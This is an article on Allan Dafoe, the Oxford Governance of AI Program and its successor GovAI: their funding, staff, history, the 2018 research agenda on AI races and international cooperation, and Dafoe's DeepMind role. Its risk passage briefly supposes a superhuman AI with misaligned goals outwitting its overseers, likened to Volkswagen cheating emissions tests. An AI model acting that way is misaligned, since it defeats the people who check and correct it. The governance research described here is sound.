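# Allan Dafoe and the Governance of AI Program at Oxford

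## How did Allan Dafoe start the Oxford programme, and how did it grow?

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the Governance of AI Program at the University of Oxford. When he began, few academics worked on the politics of advanced AI. He wrote the programme's research agenda in 2018 and left in 2021 for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One early member of his group later advised the British prime minister on AI, and others took posts in government AI offices and at the leading AI companies. The organisation, known as GovAI, still exists, although the Oxford institute that first housed it has closed.

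AI governance means the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and also the study of them. AI safety is the technical work of building AI systems that behave as intended and do no serious harm. A safety researcher might ask how to stop a system from deceiving its users, while a governance researcher would ask who should check for this, and what a company or country would lose by checking if its rivals did not. Much of the early work in both fields concerned future artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In his slides *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe described the task of AI governance as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" that best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI.

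The programme began at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and directed until it closed in April 2024. FHI's researchers studied humanity's long-term prospects and the risks that might end or permanently cripple civilisation, including machine superintelligence, the subject of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

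### From great-power war to AI

Dafoe became interested in AI before he began his career in political science. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world…* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that as an undergraduate he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book includes a chart projecting that computing power would surpass that of a dragonfly's brain, then a human's, then all human brains combined. Dafoe thought the comparison with brains was crude and Kurzweil's social forecasts were too rosy, but the chart convinced him that very powerful computers would arrive within a century.

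Dafoe started a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell, hoping the field was broad enough to let him study AI and humanity. The department leaned towards social constructivism, which explains technology by the choices and beliefs of social groups. He wrote a master's thesis on the rival idea, technological determinism, and then switched to political science, where, in his words, great-power politics "distracted" him from AI. According to the Oxford Martin School's biographical page *Allan Dafoe*, at Yale he studied the causes of peace among liberal states, and reputation and honour as motives for war. He also developed statistical methods for telling causes from correlations, and taught the final statistics course for doctoral students in political science.

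Dafoe still talked about AI at parties rather than working on it. He would take friends through the future of humanity and then reassure them that there was time, because machines were still worse than people at Go. The game has fixed rules, two players and no hidden information, so a computer that could not win at it seemed a long way from running a company or a country. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players. Dafoe had planned to start working on AI once he had tenure, but he now decided that it could not wait, and wrote to Bostrom.

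Dafoe's earlier work on reputation and war proved useful in studying AI. Scholars in that field are used to the idea that states act on what they believe other states believe, and Dafoe immediately applied it to talk of an AI arms race. He concluded that loose talk of a race can help start one. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin made it off the cuff while commenting on children's science projects, and news agencies reported it worldwide. If one government concludes from such a remark that another considers AI strategic, it has to worry about that belief whether or not it shares it.

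In the podcast interview, released on 18 May 2018, Dafoe said that "almost a dozen of us" were working in Oxford. The conversation probably took place some months earlier, since he calls the technology of the day "2017 AI".

### Three founding dates and two names

Accounts of the founding give 2016, 2017 or 2018. According to GovAI, the Yale-based Global Politics of AI Research Group began in 2016, the Oxford-based Governance of AI Program succeeded it in 2017, and the Centre for the Governance of AI succeeded the programme in 2018. GovAI's history page gives 2018 as the founding year, but its director wrote at the start of 2026, in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), that the organisation was ten years old, which implies 2016. Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, traced the programme to a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center that opened under Bostrom in 2015, and named Bostrom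 and Dafoe as the programme's co-directors.

Both names were in use for most of 2018. Dafoe was already calling the group a "Center" in the podcast. The title page of the group's research agenda, Dafoe (2018), *AI Governance*, is dated 27 August and uses the name "Centre for the Governance of AI", but Creighton's article three days later still used "Governance of AI Program". According to GovAI's annual report for 2018, the change was meant to signal growth. It does not seem to have involved a reorganisation.

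Dafoe's move to Oxford was just as gradual. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that became his largest backer, announced its first gifts, it described him as an assistant professor at Yale who would do part of the research in Oxford over the following year. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* dates those gifts to July 2017. The Oxford Martin School's biography places his Yale professorship "before 2016", but it was written years later, so the funder's notice is better evidence. Dafoe's early slides also list both affiliations. He later became an associate professor and senior research fellow at Oxford.

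### Who paid

The two gifts of July 2017 totalled $299,320 and went to Yale. They paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and for Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance for the work in Oxford. After he left Yale, Open Philanthropy gave Oxford a further £323,646 (about $430,000 at the time) for research he would direct at FHI on the global politics of advanced AI.

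The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, added $276,000, which GovAI recorded in 2018. That year the institute used money from Elon Musk to give $2 million in grants to ten projects on safe and beneficial AGI, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). The abstract in the institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) lists four lines of work: Chinese AI research and policy thinking, relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify agreements on AI, and the properties of AI systems that might guide states' policies. Dafoe and the political scientist Baobao Zhang also shared a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. All of these grants were small compared with the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy awarded to FHI as a whole in 2018, much of it conditional on hiring.

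The same grant-maker supported Dafoe at Yale and at Oxford, as well as the Oxford institute where he worked. All three of its gifts for his research, two to Yale and one to Oxford, fell under a programme on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". A funder that already takes those risks seriously will tend to choose researchers who do too, so outsiders learn little from their agreement. The arrangement also leaves a group exposed if its main donor changes its mind. None of this shows that a funder dictated a conclusion. Dafoe's side also had a fair answer in the grant abstract, which said the problem had so far "inspired very little academic work", so there were few other places to ask for money. The Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council, neither of them devoted to AI risk, also contributed.

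GovAI's funding was still concentrated in July 2022. By then, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy had therefore given roughly four-fifths of the three funders' total. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and its members supplied much of the early field's staff and funding.

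### Staffing a field without a syllabus

Carrick Flynn, the founding assistant director according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*, had been FHI's main recruiter. Ben Garfinkel came from the original Yale group. Jade Leung, then a doctoral student in international relations, and Markus Anderljung became project managers in 2018, sharing one and a half posts. Jeffrey Ding wrote the group's first widely read report on China's AI strategy, and Zhang worked with Dafoe on surveys. Dafoe told the University of Oxford that philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers had joined the political scientists. GovAI still counted only five full-time researchers at the end of 2018, so the "dozen" mentioned in the podcast must have included part-timers or visitors.

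A shortage of suitable researchers was a tighter constraint than money. Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, argued that the field was held back by a lack of people who could do "disentanglement research", Flynn's term for work on questions so tangled that nobody yet knows which concepts or methods apply. Flynn thought somebody had to work out what a good overall strategy looked like before anyone could say whether governments should want tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning, or whether a national AI laboratory would help. Clearer concepts would lead to questions that ordinary researchers could answer. Those answers would lead to policy advice, and only then could large numbers of people usefully push for it. In the meantime the group had to turn away very able applicants, because the talent for disentangling was rare and hard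 to spot until someone had shown it.

Flynn also argued in the essay that campaigning before the issues were clearer could do lasting damage, because laws are hard to reverse and it is "much easier to start an arms race than to stop it". The drawback of waiting is that governments and companies go on making decisions without advice. The essay is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

Dafoe agreed that disentangling was the highest priority and that it was hard to do at scale, but he was less strict about the order of the work. He thought the field had already found enough well-defined questions for what he called "normal science": histories of attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control, economic models of technology races, forecasting, institutional design, and studies of public opinion. A capable newcomer from another discipline could retrain within a year. He said his own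 group was held back by a lack of time, since building a community and speaking at events left less of it for research. The result, Leung told Creighton bluntly in August 2018, was that the group did not yet have policy recommendations robust enough to offer for the near term.

The programme's most widely reported publication was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which Miles Brundage led with co-authors from several institutions. It surveyed how criminals, states and others might use AI to cause harm, and how to forecast, prevent and limit such uses.

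### Two early surveys

In 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of the forecasting project AI Impacts, together with Dafoe, Zhang and Owain Evans, surveyed researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences. They released the results in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* One question asked when machines would be better than humans at every task. Dafoe told Wiblin that the combined answer was about a 10% chance within ten years and about 30% within 25, though individual answers ranged from very soon to a century or more. According to the abstract of the Future of Life Institute grant, the median researcher in "a recent survey", evidently this one, saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

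Dafoe pointed out that building AI does not make people experts at forecasting it, so he did not rely on these numbers as predictions. He needed only the weaker premise that nobody could confidently rule out such systems within a few decades. The wide spread of answers supports that premise about as well as agreement would have.

The first of those time spans has now passed, and more recent work suggests that experts can underestimate AI progress. In a 2025 study, GovAI researchers and others asked specialists and practised forecasters how growing AI capabilities would affect the risk of epidemics. They found that language models had already crossed capability thresholds that the experts had not expected until after 2030. The study covers only one narrow domain, but a late warning there would be dangerous.

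For the second study, *US Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (January 2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. Little earlier work existed, so they chose breadth over depth, asking about automation at work, cooperation between countries, the importance of various governance problems, and whom people trusted to develop and regulate AI. Zhang's main message, in a follow-up report that GovAI summarised, was that an overwhelming majority wanted AI to be carefully managed but disagreed on how. Zhang illustrated the disagreement with police use of face recognition, social media algorithms, and autonomous weapons.

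Later polls also found broad support for controlling AI. Preliminary results from a GovAI survey of more than 13,000 people in 11 countries showed overwhelming and growing agreement in Europe and the United States that AI needs careful management. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, like that for medicines, rather than industry self-regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its choice of question should be treated with some caution. Agreeing that AI needs "careful management" also commits a respondent to very little, and Zhang's point about the lack of agreement on particular policies still applies.

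### Leaving Oxford

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior post. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both jobs, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his university appointment. The group chose to become an independent non-profit and explained why in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. It had already been considering this because a non-profit would have less administrative overhead and most of its wider network worked outside Oxford.

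The original plan was for Dafoe to stay on as co-leader, but a reader of the announcement objected. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the reader argued that much research on AI regulation bears on Alphabet's share price, so an organisation led by a DeepMind employee would have a severe conflict of interest whenever it published on the subject or decided not to. GovAI answered that it would continue to study regulation, that its policy work had rarely taken sides on whether there should be more or less of it, that no single sector would hold a majority on its board, and that staff would step aside from decisions in which they had a clear stake. It also adopted a policy of not taking money from private companies. These rules address individual decisions and corporate donations, but they do less to limit a leader's influence on the choice of research topics, which is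 harder to see.

The arrangement had changed by the time GovAI relaunched, with Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president, an advisory role. Dafoe's *Select Recorded Talks* still described him as a trustee in July 2024, but he is not among the five board members in the annual report for 2025, and GovAI's staff page now lists him as an affiliate. GovAI became legally independent only some time after it left Oxford. The Centre for Effective Altruism first acted as its fiscal sponsor, and GovAI calls 2025 its first full year of independence.

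Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. GovAI had left almost three years earlier, so the closure did not end the governance work.

### GovAI in 2026

Garfinkel is now executive director, and Anderljung directs policy and research. Ding, whose China report was one of the group's first successes, sits on the board with Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Toby Ord and Helen Toner. GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to London in April 2025. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024, and ended the year with 40 full-time permanent and visiting staff. Its main funders are still Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

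The group's annual reports, including those of GovAI for 2020 and GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), allow a rough comparison over time.

| End of year | Research team | Fellowship applicants | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | – | – |
| 2019 | 7 | over 250 | 5 |
| 2020 | 9 | – | – |
| 2024 | 11 | 9,700 | 36 |
| 2025 | 17 | 18,000 | 81 |

The fellowship, a three-month research stay for people new to the field, has grown far faster than the research team. Applications rose more than fourteenfold between 2023 and 2024. Flynn complained in 2017 that the field could not absorb the people who wanted to join it. With 18,000 applicants for 81 places, that is still true, though for a different reason. The body of the report gives 81 fellows for 2025, but the director's foreword gives 74.

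The research has moved from mapping questions to much more concrete work. GovAI staff study how AI companies should manage risk, how regulators might supervise them, how to govern AI agents that act with little supervision, and how AI affects jobs. A December 2025 report by Luca Righetti, for example, addresses the tests AI companies run to see whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The test scores don't measure how much danger would result, so Righetti built a model to estimate it from the scores, using historical cases and expert estimates. In this model, if AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.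 Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and arrived at similar middle estimates, with wide uncertainty around them.

GovAI also advises companies on the safety frameworks in which they set limits on acceptable risk. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For 2026, GovAI planned to open an office in Washington, expand its research team by a quarter to a half, and have around 100 fellows.

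Many of the early staff had left before Dafoe did. By 2020 Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe were at OpenAI, and Flynn and Remco Zwetsloot had gone to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser. More recent fellows have gone to the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI estimates that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Work on AI governance also continued at Oxford after GovAI left. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, Robert Trager, who leads GovAI's work on international governance, also co-directs the university's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ord is a senior researcher at the initiative.

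## What did the 2018 research agenda argue?

GovAI was too small to cover the field Dafoe had in mind, so he set out the open questions for other people to take up. He drafted *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in July 2017 and released version 1.0 in August 2018. Most of its 53 pages are questions and suggested reading, which Dafoe connects by arguing that advanced AI could arrive within decades, that competition to build it would lead a few actors to take risks on everyone's behalf, and that only institutions prepared in advance could prevent this.

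### A laboratory on the verge of a breakthrough

Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading AI laboratory expects profound progress. Its staff conclude that a big push of 6 to 24 months would probably give them superhuman capabilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion, intelligence analysis, lie detection or AI research itself. They don't know which capability will come first, how several modest ones might combine, how hard it will be to make the systems safe, or which plan for releasing them would turn out well for the world. Dafoe described AI governance as preparing for that moment and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. New treaties and agencies usually take years to create, so a horizon of two years or less is a reason to start early.

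Citing a researcher survey he had worked on, Dafoe wrote that experts saw a real chance that AI capable of radically changing the world would arrive within a decade or two.

Dafoe called the subject transformative AI, which he defined as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Some writers reserved "transformative" for changes as large as the industrial revolution, while others applied it to the reorganisation of any industry. Dafoe chose a definition between the two. A stricter one might lead researchers to overlook developments that start small, since the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people, and a looser one would draw attention away from the largest effects. Under his definition, a system that could only break into computers might still count.

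### Four catastrophic risks

The first risk on Dafoe's list is lasting totalitarianism. Dictators have historically needed soldiers and officers willing to carry out repression, and autonomous weapons could remove that need. Cheap surveillance and reliable lie detection would help them find opponents early. The next risk is war between great powers. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive first-strike advantage might attack before that happens, or AI might speed up a crisis until leaders could no longer control it.

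The third is a broadly superhuman AI whose goals do not fully match human values, which could lead to human extinction. Dafoe compared this problem to making companies serve the public. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though it employed plenty of people with common sense and answered to regulators as intelligent as its managers. A powerful AI system might lack that common sense and be much more intelligent than its overseers.

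Finally, competition might gradually erode values, as each country or company repeatedly has to choose between what it cares about and what keeps it competitive. For example, governments might cut taxes and welfare to keep profitable AI firms from leaving, and all end up with a system they didn't want. This outcome, like an accidental war, could occur without a faulty machine or a malicious user. Dafoe called such dangers "systemic" and later adopted the term "structural risk".

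He classed all four as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible, as pollution does. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk from it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast released with the agenda, Dafoe explained why such cases are hard to govern. Towns can try different rules for a local harm and learn from the results, but countries have to agree on one policy for a harm that crosses borders, and they cannot learn by trial and error in the same way.

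Dafoe concluded from this that the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks, and that without them the world might need a technical miracle. This is more convincing for some risks than for others. Treaties and inspectors could do a great deal about surveillance states and arms races. They cannot supply a method for aligning superhuman AI if nobody has found one, although they could delay its construction until somebody does. A laboratory already has some reason to avoid causing human extinction, because its own staff would die too, but it has less reason to weigh the harm to everyone else, which is the externality.

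### Steel, builders and a city plan

Dafoe divided the field into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a new city. The technical landscape covers what AI could do, how fast it might improve and what making it safe would require, and it corresponds to the price and strength of steel. AI politics corresponds to the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city and can harm one another in pursuing them. Ideal governance corresponds to the master plan of infrastructure, laws and norms that people would choose if they could cooperate.

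A small example from the technical cluster shows how steady work can produce sudden progress. Suppose that progress depends on three inputs, for instance algorithms (X), computing power (Y) and data (Z), and that it can only be as great as the scarcest of them:

progress = MIN(X, Y, Z)

In a simple model, progress equals the smallest of three inputs, X, Y and Z. If X = 0 and Y = Z = 1, progress is MIN(0, 1, 1) = 0. X is the bottleneck, and raising it to 1 lifts progress from 0 to 1. If X and Y are both 0 and Z is 1, then Z is what Dafoe called an overhang, a stock that adds nothing until the other two inputs increase. If Z is data, more of it would make no difference in the meantime, so an observer who tracked only data would misjudge how close a jump was. Real inputs can partly replace one another, which would smooth the jump. Dafoe also noted the sceptics' best evidence, that technology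 has mostly advanced gradually and unevenly, in many places at once.

In the politics cluster, Dafoe wrote that AI could strengthen rulers but could also help citizens coordinate. For example, an American voter might promise to support a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate did the same, and software could match such promises. He also doubted that governments would control the timing of events. American intelligence knew about Soviet progress before the Sputnik satellite went up in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to play down the launch, but public alarm still reshaped American technology policy within months. A similar shock could start an AI race that leaders had hoped to avoid.

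### How a race trades away safety

Dafoe defines a race as a contest in which being ahead brings large gains, so each competitor has a reason to sacrifice other things, such as testing, transparency or democratic control, for a better chance of leading. Powerful AI may be safe only if its developers are very cautious before release, which takes time. In that case, competitors will release their systems with less care than they would all have chosen together. Governments may take over AI development and fund it heavily merely because they believe AI will decide military power.

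The size of the danger depends on the price of safety. Dafoe sorted opinions by how much preventing a catastrophe would add to the cost of building the system:

- **Easy:** about 1–10% of the development cost.
- **Medium:** about 10–100%.
- **Hard or nearly impossible:** more than 100%, like landing on the Moon without ever having made a test launch.

If safety requires little sacrifice and a slightly better system earns only slightly more, ordinary rules may be enough. If the sacrifice is moderate, people who agree on its size can still disagree about the outcome. Some optimists point out that engineers do not want their bridges to fall down, while others expect a few accidents to bring lawsuits and regulation. Pessimists reply that people may not be able to recover and learn from the first serious AI accident. They also fear that a finished system could need two more years of work to make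 it safe, but no competitor would dare to wait that long.

Dafoe left open whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He called the idea plausible and important, but asked whether it was robust, and cited an economic model in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart. If narrow leads do make a race more dangerous, leading developers should arguably stop their methods from spreading, even if that makes science less open.

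Dafoe later helped to work out an answer in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models rival states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the lagging state holds back until it catches up, so narrowing the gap raises the danger. If they are bitterly hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to try to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. The model also implies that safety research can tempt states to use a very risky technology by making it somewhat safer, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

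What rivals know about each other also affects the risk. Using a peer-reviewed model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in the race, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, open information lowers the risk unless a small lead makes victory very likely.

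Direct evidence about behaviour is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Further analysis suggested that players took more risks after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind.

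The effect of position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment leaves out the harm to bystanders on which Dafoe's argument rests. It mildly supports the view that the competitor just behind deserves as much attention as the leader. The models give a better reason to drop the rule that a wider lead is always safer, because they show that the effect of the gap depends on how hostile the rivals are.

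### When rivals cooperate

Dafoe offered six conjectures about what makes international cooperation on transformative AI more likely, and judged how AI compared with other fields on each.

| Condition | His judgement in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement | Potentially favourable, if they come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human existence |
| They otherwise trust each other | Favourable, because relations between China and the West were relatively cooperative for an arms race |
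| They agree on what compliance would mean | Unfavourable |
| Each can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| A side that keeps its word loses little if the other cheats | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| Neither has much other incentive to cheat | Unfavourable |

Dafoe's judgement on trust has held up worst. Four years later, in his paper with Stafford and Trager, he wrote that the great powers seemed to be entering "an era of heightened competition" over technologies such as AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treated the United States and China as the likely competitors in a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. According to the paper, such a race would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate even on essential safety research.

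The same paper casts doubt on the first condition. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse, so a shared awareness of danger need not lead to an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, rational states would prefer mutual restraint and lack only the trust to agree on it. Rivals would have reason to attack any project that came close to building superintelligence. Capabilities would also have to grow extremely fast to bring such an advantage, which is when developers are most likely to lose control. The two papers disagree about whether governments fear the technology more than they fear a rival having it. Better ways to check compliance would help in either case, because they partly replace trust.

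Dafoe expected cooperation to begin with informal norms, move on to limited treaties and end in permanent institutions. He described four models of an international body, each stronger than the last:

1. An agency sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. Dafoe thought this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.
2. The agency also checks compliance and authorises states to punish violations. His examples were the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
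3. The agency has enough power to enforce the rules itself.
4. The agency controls the technology. It would develop militarily important AI as a monopoly, outside the control of the great powers.

The fourth model goes back to American proposals of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Dafoe wanted researchers to find out why those proposals failed and why later arms control, such as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, succeeded. A bargain between rivals might work without a powerful agency. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself because the country that is behind has something to lose by cheating. It would ease the last of Dafoe's six conditions without requiring goodwill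 between the rivals.

### Security and autonomy

The third cluster, ideal governance, concerns what humanity would build if it could cooperate well. Dafoe saw a tension between two basic principles, security and autonomy. Security requires safe AI and a way to stop disastrous technologies in time. Autonomy covers freedom, continuity and national sovereignty. Preventing a catastrophe might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. A totalitarian government would want the same powers, so a remedy for three of the catastrophic risks could bring about the first, totalitarianism. Dafoe therefore asked for the least intrusive arrangement that would work. He pointed to elections, independent courts and divided powers, and to cryptographic methods that could let inspectors search data for violations without reading everything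 else.

Bostrom and colleagues tried to make the goals more definite without choosing a single moral theory. They asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change a person's current priorities, whatever they are, and called this a "vector field" approach because it gives directions of change rather than a destination. They arrived at twelve desiderata, or desirable features of policy.

| Area | Desiderata |
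|---|---|
| Efficiency | Rapid progress towards safe superintelligence; AI safety; drastic stabilising measures if catastrophe would otherwise follow; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk; generosity where it costs almost nothing; continuity in the distribution of wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
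| Process | Wisdom, technical understanding and thinking from first principles; speed and decisiveness; adaptable rules |

An income guarantee illustrates the method. Paying 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year each would cost about $304 trillion. For that to be 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, roughly 75 times its 2017 level of $81 trillion. That is a little over six doublings, which would take more than two centuries at the past century's pace, when output per person doubled about every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that human-level machine intelligence could shorten each doubling to a year or even a month. At such levels of wealth, a rich state could give everyone a good life for a tiny share of its income. The difference between giving 0.1% and nothing would then matter far more than the difference between 1% and 10%, however generous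 a person thinks states should be today.

In the agenda, Dafoe summarises the list but leaves out both items on population. One of them is about elections. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, whoever made the most copies would win. The list also does not resolve the tension between security and autonomy. Stabilising measures might mean a single world authority, while continuity is meant to prevent needless concentration of power, and the paper gives no way to weigh one against the other. An outside reader's *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* raised a more basic doubt about how much of what matters the list covers and why anyone should draw it up so early. Bostrom and his colleagues did not claim the list was complete. They offered the desiderata as criteria for judging later proposals, which they left to further research.

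### Objections and outdated assumptions

Dafoe acknowledged several limits in the preface. The agenda concentrates on extreme risks because it was written for readers who already prioritise them, including many effective altruists. It does not rank its questions because he thought researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests. He called ideal governance the least developed of the three clusters, and it takes up only four pages.

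Critics could object that the focus on extremes exaggerates unlikely dangers and neglects people whom AI already harms. Dafoe met the first objection often enough to list it in his early slides as "Common Misunderstanding 1". He replied there that studying a risk implies only that attention could reduce it, not that the risk is probable or that the technology does more harm than good. In the preface, he also explained that he focused more on risks than on opportunities partly because risks are often more urgent to anticipate and markets are often less likely to deal with them.

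Dafoe answered the second half by saying that present and future problems overlap. In the podcast he said that inequality, surveillance and lost jobs would justify much of the work even without any radical advance in AI. His slides (2019) list privacy, fairness and accountability among the near-term political challenges. In a later handbook chapter he argued for an "expansive" field.

These replies answer the charge of exaggeration better than the charge of neglect. The agenda mostly treats present harms as early versions of larger ones. For instance, it mentions that Google's software had labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas to make the point that Google's fix, removing the category, would not work for more advanced systems. A researcher who cares about discrimination for its own sake would find little in it to work on.

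Some of the technical assumptions are also out of date. In 2018 Dafoe wrote that AI systems were still narrow, each trained for a particular problem, and that they failed at simple common-sense puzzles. Single models now handle a wide range of tasks, including those puzzles. This weakens the agenda's plan to map separate capabilities arriving one after another, and strengthens its discussion of many arriving together. Dafoe also described basic AI research as open, but the leading companies now keep many of their most valuable methods secret. He had warned that openness might end if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or as a military or economic asset.

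## Why did Dafoe move to DeepMind, and what has the job involved?

In 2021 Dafoe joined DeepMind, which might one day be in the position he had asked readers of the 2018 agenda to imagine, that of a leading AI laboratory preparing for a breakthrough. He explained why in his second interview with 80,000 Hours, released in February 2025. He was already informally advising Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg, another of its founders, on AGI. He thought his advice would count for more from inside the company, where he would better understand the decisions they faced and could reach other decision-makers.

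Dafoe also argued that, historically, a great deal in a crisis depends on who is in the room, what ideas they bring and what kind of people they are. He considered AI probably the most important historical development of all, and thought DeepMind very likely to influence it. He therefore thought its leaders were worth advising, and worth strengthening if they grasped the full stakes, cared about safety, were competent to build what they intended, and had the wisdom to make hard decisions under uncertainty. He judged Hassabis and Legg "extremely impressive" on these counts.

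### What an insider gives up

Dafoe formed his opinion of the two men before he worked for them, so it did not simply reflect an employee's loyalty. Still, outsiders cannot check it, because they do not see the advice he gives or learn whether it changed a decision. A well-known governance scholar on the staff may reassure regulators even when the company ignores him. Relying on individuals also works only while they stay in charge and their competitors leave them room to be careful. Dafoe's own research on how competition narrows people's choices gives reason to doubt that they will have much room.

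His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the related problem that a company has an enormous conflict of interest when it judges whether its own product is too dangerous to sell. He asked what Google DeepMind was doing to hand such decisions to somebody else. Dafoe replied that governing the most capable models would need several layers, including government regulation and third-party evaluation. He called the companies' own rules a "first best guess" and an invitation for others to join in, and said that a separate standard for each company would be bad for the companies and for society. This answers the charge that Google wants to regulate itself forever, but as an employee Dafoe still lacks the independence of an outside critic.

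Wiblin also described the anger of people who want AI development paused and who say companies are exposing the whole world to a possible disaster without its consent. Dafoe said the public's concern should be taken seriously and addressed partly through education and partly through better governance. He added that many people worry about jobs and other near-term effects, and that companies should make sure the benefits arrive. Those benefits may ease public unease, but they would not address the complaint about consent.

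GovAI's independence supplies some of what Dafoe gave up. Its staff can criticise Google in public, and in 2026 one of them did.

### Titles and team

Dafoe first led DeepMind's Long-term Strategy and Governance team as a senior staff research scientist, according to the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. By July 2024 Dafoe was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, and oversaw policy, strategy, risk assessment, safeguards and tests for dangerous capabilities.

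Dafoe is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance. GovAI uses that title on its staff page, and Dafoe used it on his homepage in March 2026. The Oxford Martin School still uses the older title, as does GovAI on his individual profile. The new title drops the word "safety", but that alone does not show that someone else has taken over the testing work.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe divided his team's work into frontier safety, frontier governance and frontier planning. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini. For safety, the team runs dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm, forecasts when such capabilities will arrive, and plans how to manage them. For governance, it advises on norms, policies, regulations and institutions. For planning, it looks further ahead,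 to problems that may appear on the way to AGI. Dafoe called the team "quite small" and said it worked closely with Google's technical safety, responsibility and policy staff.

### From a test to a response

The frontier safety work led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for handling extreme risks from its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

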